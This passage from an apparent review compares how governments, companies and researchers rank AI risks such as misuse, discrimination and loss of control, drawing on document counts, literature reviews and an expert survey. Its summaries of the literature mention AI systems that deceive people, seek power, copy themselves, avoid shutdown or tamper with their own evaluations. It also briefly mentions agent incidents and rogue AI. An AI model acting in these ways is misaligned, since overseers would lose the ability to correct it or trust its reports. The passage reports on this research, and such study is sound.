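| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19% | 38% |
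| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 5% |

Federal documents most often discuss whether AI systems are secure and reliable, and whether competition will push developers or countries to release unsafe ones. Both topics come up more often than any of the three risks in the common claim. Of those three, the documents discuss cyberattacks and weapons most often, then discrimination, and AI pursuing its own goals much less often. When they discuss cyberattacks and weapons or discrimination, they cover the two in equal detail.

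Broader definitions probably widen the lead of misuse. Fraud alone appears in 160 documents. Fairness has a second subdomain, unequal performance across groups, which appears in 84. Together, the two fairness subdomains appear in at most 171 documents, and in fewer if any document mentions both. The study's appendix introduces a small doubt because it swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. If the language model used the swapped definitions, the two counts would change places, but both would remain above the count for discrimination.

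Few documents cover inequality and jobs, whereas public-sector documents from 2016 to 2019 stressed jobs and growth. The earlier documents came from many countries and included national AI strategies, so the difference may not reflect a loss of interest. The least covered risks are AI welfare, which no document mentions, and risks from several AI systems interacting, which nine mention.

The 13% for discrimination looks low next to the AI Risk Repository, where all six documents from governments and the United Nations cover it. But the repository's documents are broad classifications of risk, while most of the federal documents have a narrow subject, such as a bill on training procurement officials. The repository shows what officials include when they try to list all the risks, and the federal sample shows what legislators and agencies choose to write about.

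The way AGORA selects documents also reduces its coverage of discrimination. The archive excludes most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and US civil rights law already forbids employers and lenders from discriminating, whether or not they use software. Legislators may therefore see less need for a new AI law on discrimination than on model security. Hung and colleagues raise a similar point about finance. A panel of 272 experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on each broad domain of risk mention finance. The sector is already heavily regulated, so sparse coverage in AI documents doesn't prove that its risks go unmanaged.

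The counts weight all documents equally, so a bill that never passed counts as much as an executive order that directed every federal agency. They exclude classified documents, which might raise the figures for cyberattacks and weapons. They also end before the agent incidents of mid-2026, which might raise the figure for AI pursuing its own goals.

The classifications are approximate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language. Its *AI Governance Map* warns against concluding that "governance failure" is among the most covered risks, because the model did not interpret the category accurately enough. The table therefore omits this category, although Hung and colleagues report it in 267 documents.

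Results for the full archive of about 1,000 documents are similar. Security, robustness, privacy and transparency are among the most covered risks, and AI welfare, concentrated power and environmental harm are among the least. The similarity adds little independent support, because most of the archive is the same US federal documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the patterns do not represent AI governance worldwide.

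*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* reports a similar result for societal harm from a smaller exercise. One person scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and societal risks received almost no coverage, and companies' own voluntary rules best covered the risks from the most advanced models. The exact figures deserve little weight because only one person did the scoring, but the scale measures whether provisions have consequences more directly than a count of mentions does.

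### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is hard to assign to a single author type. The UK government provided the secretariat, and more than 30 countries and several international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations, nominated experts to advise on it. But its authors, who are mostly academics and other independent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, had the final say over the text.

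Four of the eight sections in the report's chapter on risks cover malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two cover malfunctions, one on unreliable systems and one on loss of control. The last two cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. No section is devoted to discrimination.

The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and concentrated markets. The second edition focuses more narrowly on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Bias is an established problem that also affects much simpler software, so the new scope mostly excludes it. The change is weak evidence of how serious the authors think discrimination is, and many of them worked on both editions.

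The report puts misuse ahead of fairness, but its bearing on the common claim depends on its classification. If it counts as a government document, it is another example, alongside the EU's code, of a government document that does so. The AI Risk Repository labels the 2025 edition academic, and under that label it is evidence against the idea that academics put fairness first.

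## Which risks do academic and AI safety researchers stress?

Many safety researchers work at universities, so academics and safety researchers are not separate groups, contrary to the common claim. It is better to compare research on AI ethics with research on AI safety, whoever employs the authors. Fairness ranks first in the ethics literature on generative AI, which fits the claim, but safety, which includes loss of control, ranks second. Safety researchers also write about much more than loss of control. Most of the categories in two of their best-known frameworks cover misuse, competition and negligence.

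### The ethics literature on generative AI

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviews 179 documents on systems that produce text, images or other content. Hagendorff searched Google Scholar, a preprint server and the philosophy database PhilPapers with 29 keywords, and gave five prompts to Elicit, an AI search tool. He took only the first 25 or 50 results from each search and collected 1,674 results from 2021 onwards. He removed duplicates, screened the rest and kept 162 documents, then added 17 from their reference lists and from newer publications.

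Hagendorff labelled every passage that made a claim about harms, benefits or what people ought to do. He grouped the resulting 378 issues into 19 topics and ranked the topics by how often they came up. Fairness was "by far" the most discussed. Safety came second, followed by harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. Alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human values, came ninth, cybercrime tenth, and job losses and other economic effects twelfth.

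This supports the idea that academic work on ethics puts fairness first. It offers less support for the idea that such work stresses societal harm in general, since job losses and environmental damage ranked low. However, Hagendorff's fairness topic is broad and includes racist or sexist output, the concentration of power in large AI companies, unequal access to AI in poorer countries, and systems that impose one culture's values on another.

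Both the safety and alignment topics include loss of control. The safety topic covers AI systems that deceive people, seek power, copy themselves or avoid being shut down, and the possible catastrophic effects of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The alignment topic adds models that tamper with their own evaluations or exploit flaws in how their developers reward them. Ethics principles that organisations published before 2020 rarely discussed such risks, and Hagendorff found that both fairness and safety had become more prominent since then.

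The safety topic, which ranks second, includes the use of AI to plan biological attacks as well as loss of control. Other kinds of misuse appear under cybercrime and under harmful content, which includes deliberate disinformation. Grouping all misuse into a single topic could change the ranking considerably.

The review also mixes authors from different institutions, drawing on DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks and its paper about testing models for extreme risks. Hagendorff did not sort the documents by employer, so his ranking describes a field of research rather than the work of university staff alone. The field also overlaps with safety research. Hagendorff's single paragraph on safety cites one overview of catastrophic risks by safety researchers nine times.

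Hagendorff warns that a risk can be discussed often without being well supported by evidence. He traced the claim that language models can help people create pathogens through citations and found only a handful of experiments, which he thought did not show that models helped more than search engines did. He made similar criticisms of claims about cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses, and described shutdown evasion and power-seeking as "fictitious threats". His review dates from February 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so his assessment of the evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control is out of date. His ranking is still useful as a record of what researchers wrote about.

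### Two frameworks by safety researchers

The overview that Hagendorff cites so often is by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They divide catastrophic risks into four groups, each with a different kind of cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause. Terrorists might use AI to create a deadly pathogen, for example.
- AI races have a structural cause. Competition between armies or companies could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems.
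- Organisational risks have an accidental cause, such as poor safety practices at an AI developer.
- Rogue AIs have an internal cause. A system might pursue a flawed measure of what people want, or its goals might change over time.

Only the last group directly fits this report's definition of loss of control. AI races could also leave people unable to take back the power they have given away, but each AI system might have done exactly what its owner wanted.

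Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts risks to society by whether anyone intends to cause harm, according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two of *TASRA*'s six types involve deliberate harm, by criminals and by states. In a third, many developers contribute to a harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. In the other three, AI has a bigger effect than its creators expected, AI has a worse effect than they expected, or creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.

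| Source of harm | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm by people | Malicious use | Criminal weaponisation; state weaponisation |
| Competition or shared responsibility | AI races | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Accidents and negligence | Organisational risks | Bigger effects than expected; worse effects than expected; wilful indifference |
| AI systems with harmful goals | Rogue AIs | No separate type |

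Misuse therefore has as many categories as loss of control in the first framework, and more in the second. The higher count doesn't mean Critch and Russell worry more about misuse, because a system that escapes human control could fall under several of their types, depending on who built it and what its builders expected it to do. They also split weaponisation into two types, which raises its share of the entries.

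Still, the frameworks show that safety researchers care about much besides loss of control. The claim that their focus is narrow is partly right, because both frameworks focus on harm to whole societies and neither has a category for discrimination. Unjust outcomes can count as wilful indifference in Critch and Russell's scheme, but only if they affect society on a large scale and the creators knowingly allow them. An employer's biased hiring tool would usually fall outside both frameworks.

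Slattery and colleagues label Critch and Russell's framework as university work because both were at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, part of the University of California, Berkeley. The framework is one example of the safety research counted in the repository's academic figures.

### What counts as AI safety research?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They argue that this idea could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It could also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They think research on existential risk should continue as one part of a field that resembles safety engineering in aviation or medicine.

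To support this view, they reviewed papers listed in two research indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, by 1 November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, use a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and contain a more general term such as "model", "data" or "train". This gave them 2,666 papers. They found another 117, including some preprints, by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risks they addressed.

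The eight types of risk, from most to least common, were:

1. Noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or distorted images
2. Lack of monitoring, including systems whose decisions nobody can explain
3. Poorly specified systems, which do not meet the needs of the people using them
4. Lack of control enforcement, including agents whose goals differ from human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration, in which a system learns by trying dangerous actions
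6. Adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs or training data to make a system fail
7. Changing conditions, in which a system meets data unlike the data it learned from
8. Undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction or threaten humanity

Existential risk falls in the least common group, which supports the argument that most research on safe AI has more ordinary aims. But the fourth group also includes work on loss of control, such as research on how a system might develop goals its developers did not choose. Ranking the groups separately therefore makes loss of control look rarer than it would if all the papers on it were counted together.

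The search terms also favour ordinary engineering. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so it brings in papers on problems such as classifying data with incorrect labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed papers that did not present safe AI as part of their motivation, but the terms still affected which papers they considered. Their search left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers often publish. They acknowledge that it also missed much of the research that AI companies release themselves.

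The review therefore shows that most peer-reviewed papers on making AI safe are not about extreme risks. It provides little evidence about the safety researchers meant in the common claim, who by definition study severe failures of advanced AI. The review could count a journal article on filtering errors from medical images as safety research, though its author may have no connection with that community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study comes closer to covering that community because they selected papers partly by organisation.

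### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

It would make little sense to contrast the priorities of AI safety and AI ethics if the same people wrote about both. Roytburg and Miller measured how often people do so in papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both.

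The near-equal totals depend on the choice of conferences, so they don't show that academics give the two fields equal attention. The 12 conferences include two that specialise in ethics and society, one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and several large general ones. Company researchers also publish at all of them.

Roytburg and Miller limited their co-authorship analysis to authors with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations take place within one field, and describe the divide as a "structural reality". But 51% of these authors had written both safety and ethics papers, while 27% had written only safety papers and 22% only ethics papers.

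The 83.1% figure appears to leave out everyone with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors, which leaves 26.5% with people outside that group. For ethics authors, the outside share is 31.8%. If all of these outside links are between safety and ethics authors, then for every 100 of them there are about 277 links among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors. Links within a field would then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure without counting any author with a mixed record.

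Researchers who specialise in one field mostly write with others in that field. If they chose co-authors at random, only about half of their co-author links would stay within it. But the result doesn't mean that four-fifths of all collaboration in AI safety and ethics stays within one field. The figure for mixed authors probably overstates how many people work seriously on both, because an author could get this label from one paper that contained a single keyword from the other field.

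Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors, which link people who have never worked together through one or more collaborators. They could connect 16.9% of pairs consisting of a safety author and an ethics author within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The divide makes such connections modestly less common.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between safety and ethics research depends on a small number of people is harder to interpret. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was still 53% with the safety and ethics labels shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the network's general structure, in which a few prolific researchers have many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

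Some of the separation may reflect a disagreement about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that already affect marginalised groups. Some engineers object that ethics research's demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller think these arguments underlie the divide, but co-authorship records can't show why people chose their collaborators.

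### Company and university papers compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of companies and universities. It covers papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

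The team divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities published more safety and reliability papers than the companies did, but devoted a smaller share of their generative AI research to those topics.

A language model sorted the safety and reliability papers into eight categories using their titles and abstracts. Company research focused more on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in university research, at least by citations. This fits the claim that academics stress fairness more than companies do.

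Strauss and colleagues go further in their summary, writing that only academics now give attention to research on ethics and bias. That is probably too strong, because their sample excludes the technical documents that companies publish with their models. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that leading developers regularly discussed discrimination in such documents.

The companies' interest in alignment does not fit well with the common claim, which associates alignment with safety researchers and misuse with companies. But alignment research includes work that is not always about loss of control, such as training a model on human feedback to follow instructions, which also makes it a better product. Companies would have commercial reasons to do this work even if they had no concern about AI systems escaping human control.

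Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with particular risks. Misinformation, disinformation, spam or phishing appeared in 53 university papers (1.5%) and eight company papers (0.5%). Disinformation, spam and phishing usually involve deliberate misuse, so this result runs against the idea that companies write more about misuse than academics do. However, it covers only a small part of misuse because the search terms did not include cyberattacks or weapons.

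Factual errors, coding errors and hallucinations appeared in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Persuasion, addiction and related behaviour appeared in about 0.4% of each group's papers. These are small numbers of papers, so a few more on one subject could change the comparison. Keyword searches also miss papers that discuss the same problem in different words.

Research papers may not reflect what companies emphasise elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues say that when AI companies disclose risks from products already in use, they focus almost entirely on malicious use and ignore profitable uses that could do as much harm. One of their examples is an Anthropic report on people who used its models for fraud and influence campaigns. They did not count such disclosures, so this is an informed criticism, not a measurement comparable with their results on papers.

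Company research also has disproportionate influence on the field. The average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Counting papers therefore gives a reasonable picture of what each group writes, but weighting them by citations shifts that picture towards company interests.

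The sample represents a small group of wealthy institutions, and all the universities are in the United States. It contains few papers from Meta and many from Google DeepMind, which published 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, so the company results largely reflect Google's research. Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but they note that researchers often move between the two. The same person could appear in the university figures one year and in the company figures the next.

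### Do individual experts differ as their documents do?

Documents are an indirect guide to what people think. A company researcher may worry most about inequality but write a cybersecurity policy because that is her job. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question in a survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare many AI risks. In it, 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries rated the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository.

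#### Who took part

The team recruited people through email, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It could track responses only for the emails and recommendations, which reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

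These rules produced a panel of AI risk specialists rather than a cross-section of academics or company staff. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

The panel may also include few people from the leading AI developers. Many participants are named as authors of the study, and none of its 188 authors lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft as an affiliation, though some list IBM, Cisco or smaller companies. About 40 authors describe themselves as independent and some participants remained anonymous, so the list is an incomplete record of the panel's affiliations. Still, even a breakdown by employer would probably reveal little about the companies whose documents feature most often in the common claim.

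#### How the experts ranked the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The team converted the answers into an average severity from 1 to 5. Separately, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

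The table shows every risk that ranked in the top five on either measure. The estimates assume that governments and organisations take no new action against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside the top five |
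| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | Not among the five reported | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | Outside the top five | Not among the five reported | 21.6% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks for severity, so the order of the top five means little. The experts did not agree closely about their main concerns either. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but just over a quarter of the panel chose them, compared with the roughly 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked three at random.

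Misuse and some societal harms, especially the concentration of power, rank highly on both measures. Unfair discrimination isn't in the top five on either. The panel's rankings therefore differ from those in the ethics literature, where fairness came first by a wide margin.

The severity scale may partly explain this. It covers discrimination and civil rights as well as deaths and financial losses, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic result of gradual social change. Discrimination can affect millions of people without any single event that looks like a disaster. However, discrimination also missed the top five in the question about top concerns, which did not require experts to use this scale. The mix of specialists on the panel could also explain the result.

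Loss of control is harder to rank. The closest risk in the study, AI misalignment, was outside the top five on both measures. The experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, or 9% if governments and organisations took practical and affordable precautions. Some concern about loss of control also falls under dangerous capabilities, which includes harm from misaligned systems, malicious people and technical failures. The survey can't show how much each of these contributed to that category's high rating.

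The two measures also come from different groups of people. Each severity rating reflects only the experts who said they knew about that risk, 34 to 163 people depending on the risk. Specialists may take their own subject more seriously than others do. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Some risks ranked very differently on it. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, came 20th for severity and eighth among top concerns.

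The experts answered before the agent incidents of 2026, so their views on loss of control may have changed since. They already disagreed more about the severity of misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, for which there is little historical evidence.

#### What a breakdown by employer would add

Saeri and colleagues report ratings for the whole panel, not separately for company staff and academics or for safety and ethics researchers, so readers can't tell whether priorities differ between institutions. A high overall rating for weapons could come from strong concern in one group and indifference in another, or from moderate concern in both. The team has published its data, so other researchers could compare the groups if the files record participants' employers. They would need to compare people with similar expertise, since a company's cybersecurity specialist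 and a university's labour economist could disagree because of their fields rather than their employers.

A survey question about AI safety in general doesn't show which risks researchers have in mind. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted their field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later survey defined safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. A researcher worried about unreliable medical software could agree as readily as one worried about loss of control. The 68% also combines respondents from all employers and fields. To test the common claim, a survey would have to name specific risks, make people choose between them, and report the answers by both employer and field.

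## Does the author's institution cause the difference?

An author's institution probably affects which risks a framework stresses, partly by influencing which kinds of document the author writes. It is much harder to show that a company and a university would stress different risks in the same kind of document. Their documents also tend to differ in date, length and subject, and any of these differences could lead them to stress different risks.

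### Explanations that compete with authorship

Document type is the most obvious alternative explanation. In an invented example, a researcher collects 20 company documents and 40 university documents and counts how many put misuse first.

| | Usage policies | Taxonomies | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| University | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 32 (25%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |

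Overall, company documents put misuse first twice as often as university documents do. But company usage policies put misuse first at the same rate as university ones, and the same is true of taxonomies. The gap arises only because 80% of the company documents are policies, compared with 20% of the university ones. If the universities had written policies and taxonomies in the same proportions as the companies, 75% of their documents would have put misuse first, the same share as for the companies.

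Equal rates in a sample this small would not prove that authorship has no effect within a document type. If one more of the four company taxonomies put misuse first, their rate would double to 50%.

Dates can mislead in the same way. AI developers have written more about cyberattacks and weapons in recent years, so comparing new company safety frameworks with older university taxonomies could make companies seem more concerned with misuse, even if universities' interest had grown just as fast. Length can also mislead, because a longer document has room for more risks, and the company ethics documents from before 2020 were much shorter than those from other sectors.

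The kind of AI under discussion also limits which risks an author can sensibly list. Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate, but it can't help anyone build a weapon. A general-purpose language model might do both. Two authors with the same worries will therefore list different risks if one writes about hiring software and the other about language models.

Syntheses try to control for some of the other differences between documents through their selection rules, but these rules can also distort the comparison. Schiff and colleagues excluded documents about a single technology, which made their sample more uniform but also removed some of the documents most likely to discuss weapons, such as those on military robots. In the AI Risk Repository, coverage of discrimination and of cyberattacks varied about as much with how the team found a document as with who wrote it.

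Even together, author type and document type don't explain many of the differences. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework covers large-scale discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion but not loss of control, while NAVER's covers loss of control but not discrimination. Both are company safety frameworks, so something more specific to each company must account for the difference.

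### When document type is part of the effect

Comparing only documents of the same type can hide a real effect of the author's institution. Companies write usage policies because they have customers, and academics write taxonomies because their careers depend on publishing research. Suppose that this fully explains the different proportions of document types in the invented example. Being a company would then have raised the share of documents that put misuse first from 37.5% to 75%, yet a comparison within each document type would find no effect. Statisticians call document type a mediator here, because the institution affects which risk comes first through the type of document it produces.

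The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing taxonomies is the way to find out whether a company's taxonomy has a different slant from a university's. But a study of how companies affect the overall discussion of AI risk should include the effect of their choosing to write so many policies.

However, institutions do not always choose which type of document to write. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet regulatory obligations, so the document exists partly because of regulators. Attributing every effect of document type to authorship would credit companies with some decisions that governments made.

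Comparisons within a document type can also involve unusual authors. A university that writes a usage policy for AI probably runs an AI system with many users, so it resembles a company more than most universities do. If its policy resembled a company's, we would learn little about what a typical university would write.

How a document was written is also hard to separate from who wrote it. Schiff and colleagues found that documents written with little outside participation covered fewer ethical topics, and most company documents were written this way. They say their results suggest that differences in participation lead to different priorities, but they add in a footnote that the correlations are inconclusive and the causes need more study. The footnote is safer to rely on because their regressions tested one explanatory factor at a time, so they could not separate the effect of limited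 participation from that of being a company or writing a short document.

### Responsibilities and motives

Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations stress different issues because they see their responsibilities differently. Governments think of the whole public, companies of shareholders and customers, and non-governmental organisations of holding the other two to account. This would explain why governments wrote about jobs and growth, while companies emphasised issues that affect customers. But the team proposed this to explain results it already had, so the fit with those results is not an independent test.

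A division of responsibility can be reasonable, since a software company has no special knowledge of unemployment insurance. It can also be convenient, because a company that treats ethics as a matter of designing better software can avoid questions about its business practices. Governments leave things out on similar grounds. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) describes a Finnish government report on AI and work that includes the view that social policy should protect the most vulnerable people, but makes no proposals for social policy because its mandate did not cover it.

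The same team proposed six motives for publishing an AI ethics document and developed them further two years later. In the later version, by Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, the motives form three pairs:

| | First motive | Second motive |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Benefit society and reduce harm | Gain an economic or political advantage |
| Strategies | Plan changes inside the organisation | Influence the outside world, including regulation |
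| Signals | Appear socially responsible | Appear to be a leader in AI |

An organisation can have several of these motives at once, and the same text can serve either a selfish or a public-spirited one. In 2018, for example, Microsoft published a short book arguing that AI needed to mature before governments wrote rules for it. A company might say this to avoid expensive regulation or because it thinks early rules would work badly, and readers can't tell which from the argument alone.

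Governments have self-interested motives too, so the common suspicion that only companies write from self-interest, while everyone else writes from concern, is too simple. In its AI strategy, Mexico expressed pride in being the "first nation in Latin America to join this elite club". Denmark, the UK, Canada and France all saw ethical AI as a chance to stand out from other countries, so a government might stress fairness partly for competitive reasons.

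The typology lists possible motives, but the evidence does not show which motive led an author to stress which risk. In the 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic method for inferring motives. Stated motives may not be the real ones, and an organisation may have competing motives across several documents. The typology also gives no clear prediction about the common claim, because a company that wants to appear responsible could stress misuse, fairness or loss of control, depending on what its audience cares about.

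### What an author can control

Authors may also stress the risks they can do something about. A company can block requests for malicious software much more easily than it can prevent unemployment, which might explain why usage policies concentrate on misuse. But a company can also retrain a model that gives biased answers, and Schiff and colleagues found that companies emphasised bias and transparency, which both appear to have technical solutions. Practical control therefore better explains why companies neglect some societal harms than why they would put misuse ahead of fairness.

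Writing about risks within one's control is useful because readers learn about problems that someone can fix. But it can also lead authors to define a problem by what is easy to measure. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with AI policy experts about company influence. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the height of AI ethics, and thought this distracted from AI's effects on jobs, economic inequality and democratic control.

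A company's exposure to a risk could matter as much as its control over that risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks with experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. This comparison can help separate the two explanations. If banks acted on fraud but ignored another risk that experts considered just as serious for finance, exposure alone could not explain the banks' priorities. The difference might come from what they can control or what they would rather not discuss.

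### Liability and reputation

Legal liability gives a company reasons both to mention risks and to describe them narrowly. Schiff and colleagues note, for instance, that a demanding definition of explainability could expose developers to more scrutiny and legal liability. A company might choose a weaker definition to protect itself, or to avoid promising something its engineers can't deliver.

The law encourages disclosure in other documents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines the annual reports (10-Ks) that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The study sorts the AI risks in these reports into legal, competitive and reputational risks, which concern harm to the company itself, and societal risks, which it divides further using the AI Risk Repository's categories.

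A 10-K is written for investors, which can change how a company describes a risk. Discrimination by a hiring tool might appear as a possible lawsuit against the employer, with little about the rejected applicants. Investors have a legitimate need for this information, so the framing is not necessarily callous. A less generous reading is that companies tell investors more than they tell others because investors could sue them for staying silent.

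Companies concerned about their reputation would stress whatever risks the public worries about. In the 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues suggest that appearing responsible can reduce the risk of protests and boycotts or make a product more attractive. If so, a company might have stressed fairness when biased algorithms were in the news and cyberattacks after the agent incidents of 2026. But a company responding only to new evidence would have done the same, so a change in emphasis after a scandal can't show whether a company is protecting its image or has learned something.

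### Hiring and funding

An institution can also affect what people write about by choosing whom to hire and what to fund, without changing anyone's mind. Experts brought up industry influence on academia in 10 of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted. Companies pay for laboratories, research centres and professorships, and academics often depend on companies for the computing power needed to study large models. Interviewees worried that this steers researchers towards questions useful to industry.

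A former congressional staffer told the team that companies can support people who already agree with them, rather than paying others to change their views. If funding works this way, companies influence which work exists even if no individual researcher is biased, because researchers with other interests have fewer resources.

Companies can also hire specialists for innocent reasons. A company whose models can find security flaws needs cybersecurity specialists, who will naturally write about cyberattacks. The same staffer described a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange presented the views of former officials it had hired for their experience fighting cybercrime. They offered useful expertise mixed with points that suited the company. Expertise and self-interest can therefore influence the same document, and counting the risks it mentions will not separate their effects.

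If company funding makes university research more like company research, comparing the two will understate the companies' influence. A small difference between them could then mean either that institutions hardly matter or that companies strongly influence universities.

Collaboration makes the groups even harder to separate. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) classified papers from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, by their authors' affiliations. It found 1,163 papers with only academic authors, 122 with only industry authors and 613 with both, so 83% of the papers with an industry affiliation also had an academic one. Comparing purely academic papers with purely industry ones would leave out most company research.

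Past employment also complicates the question. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. A large share of them had been affiliated with DeepMind at some point. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that critics of the industry may have close ties to it, and that such ties don't always prevent criticism.

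### Company participation in writing official rules

Companies may influence government documents as well as their own. Officials often need help from companies, which know more than governments do about how their own systems work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask for advice from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

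Wei and colleagues call industry influence regulatory capture only when it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so good advice from a company would not count. This definition is sensible but hard to apply because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about those goals will also disagree about whether a policy is captured.

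The team interviewed the experts in January and February 2024. The participants included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and other non-profits, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The most common concerns were agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy such as private meetings and social events, which came up in 13. The interviewer had shown participants a list of possible mechanisms, so these figures don't show how many would have raised the subjects unprompted. Most participants did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

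Agenda-setting is the mechanism most relevant to emphasis because it affects which problems officials consider. One expert said companies hold workshops and presentations that frame which harms matter. Another believed that a focus on generated text and images drew attention away from the use of AI in policing, surveillance and the military. Others worried that companies' safety policies, including the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such influence is not always harmful and that self-regulation can be beneficial.

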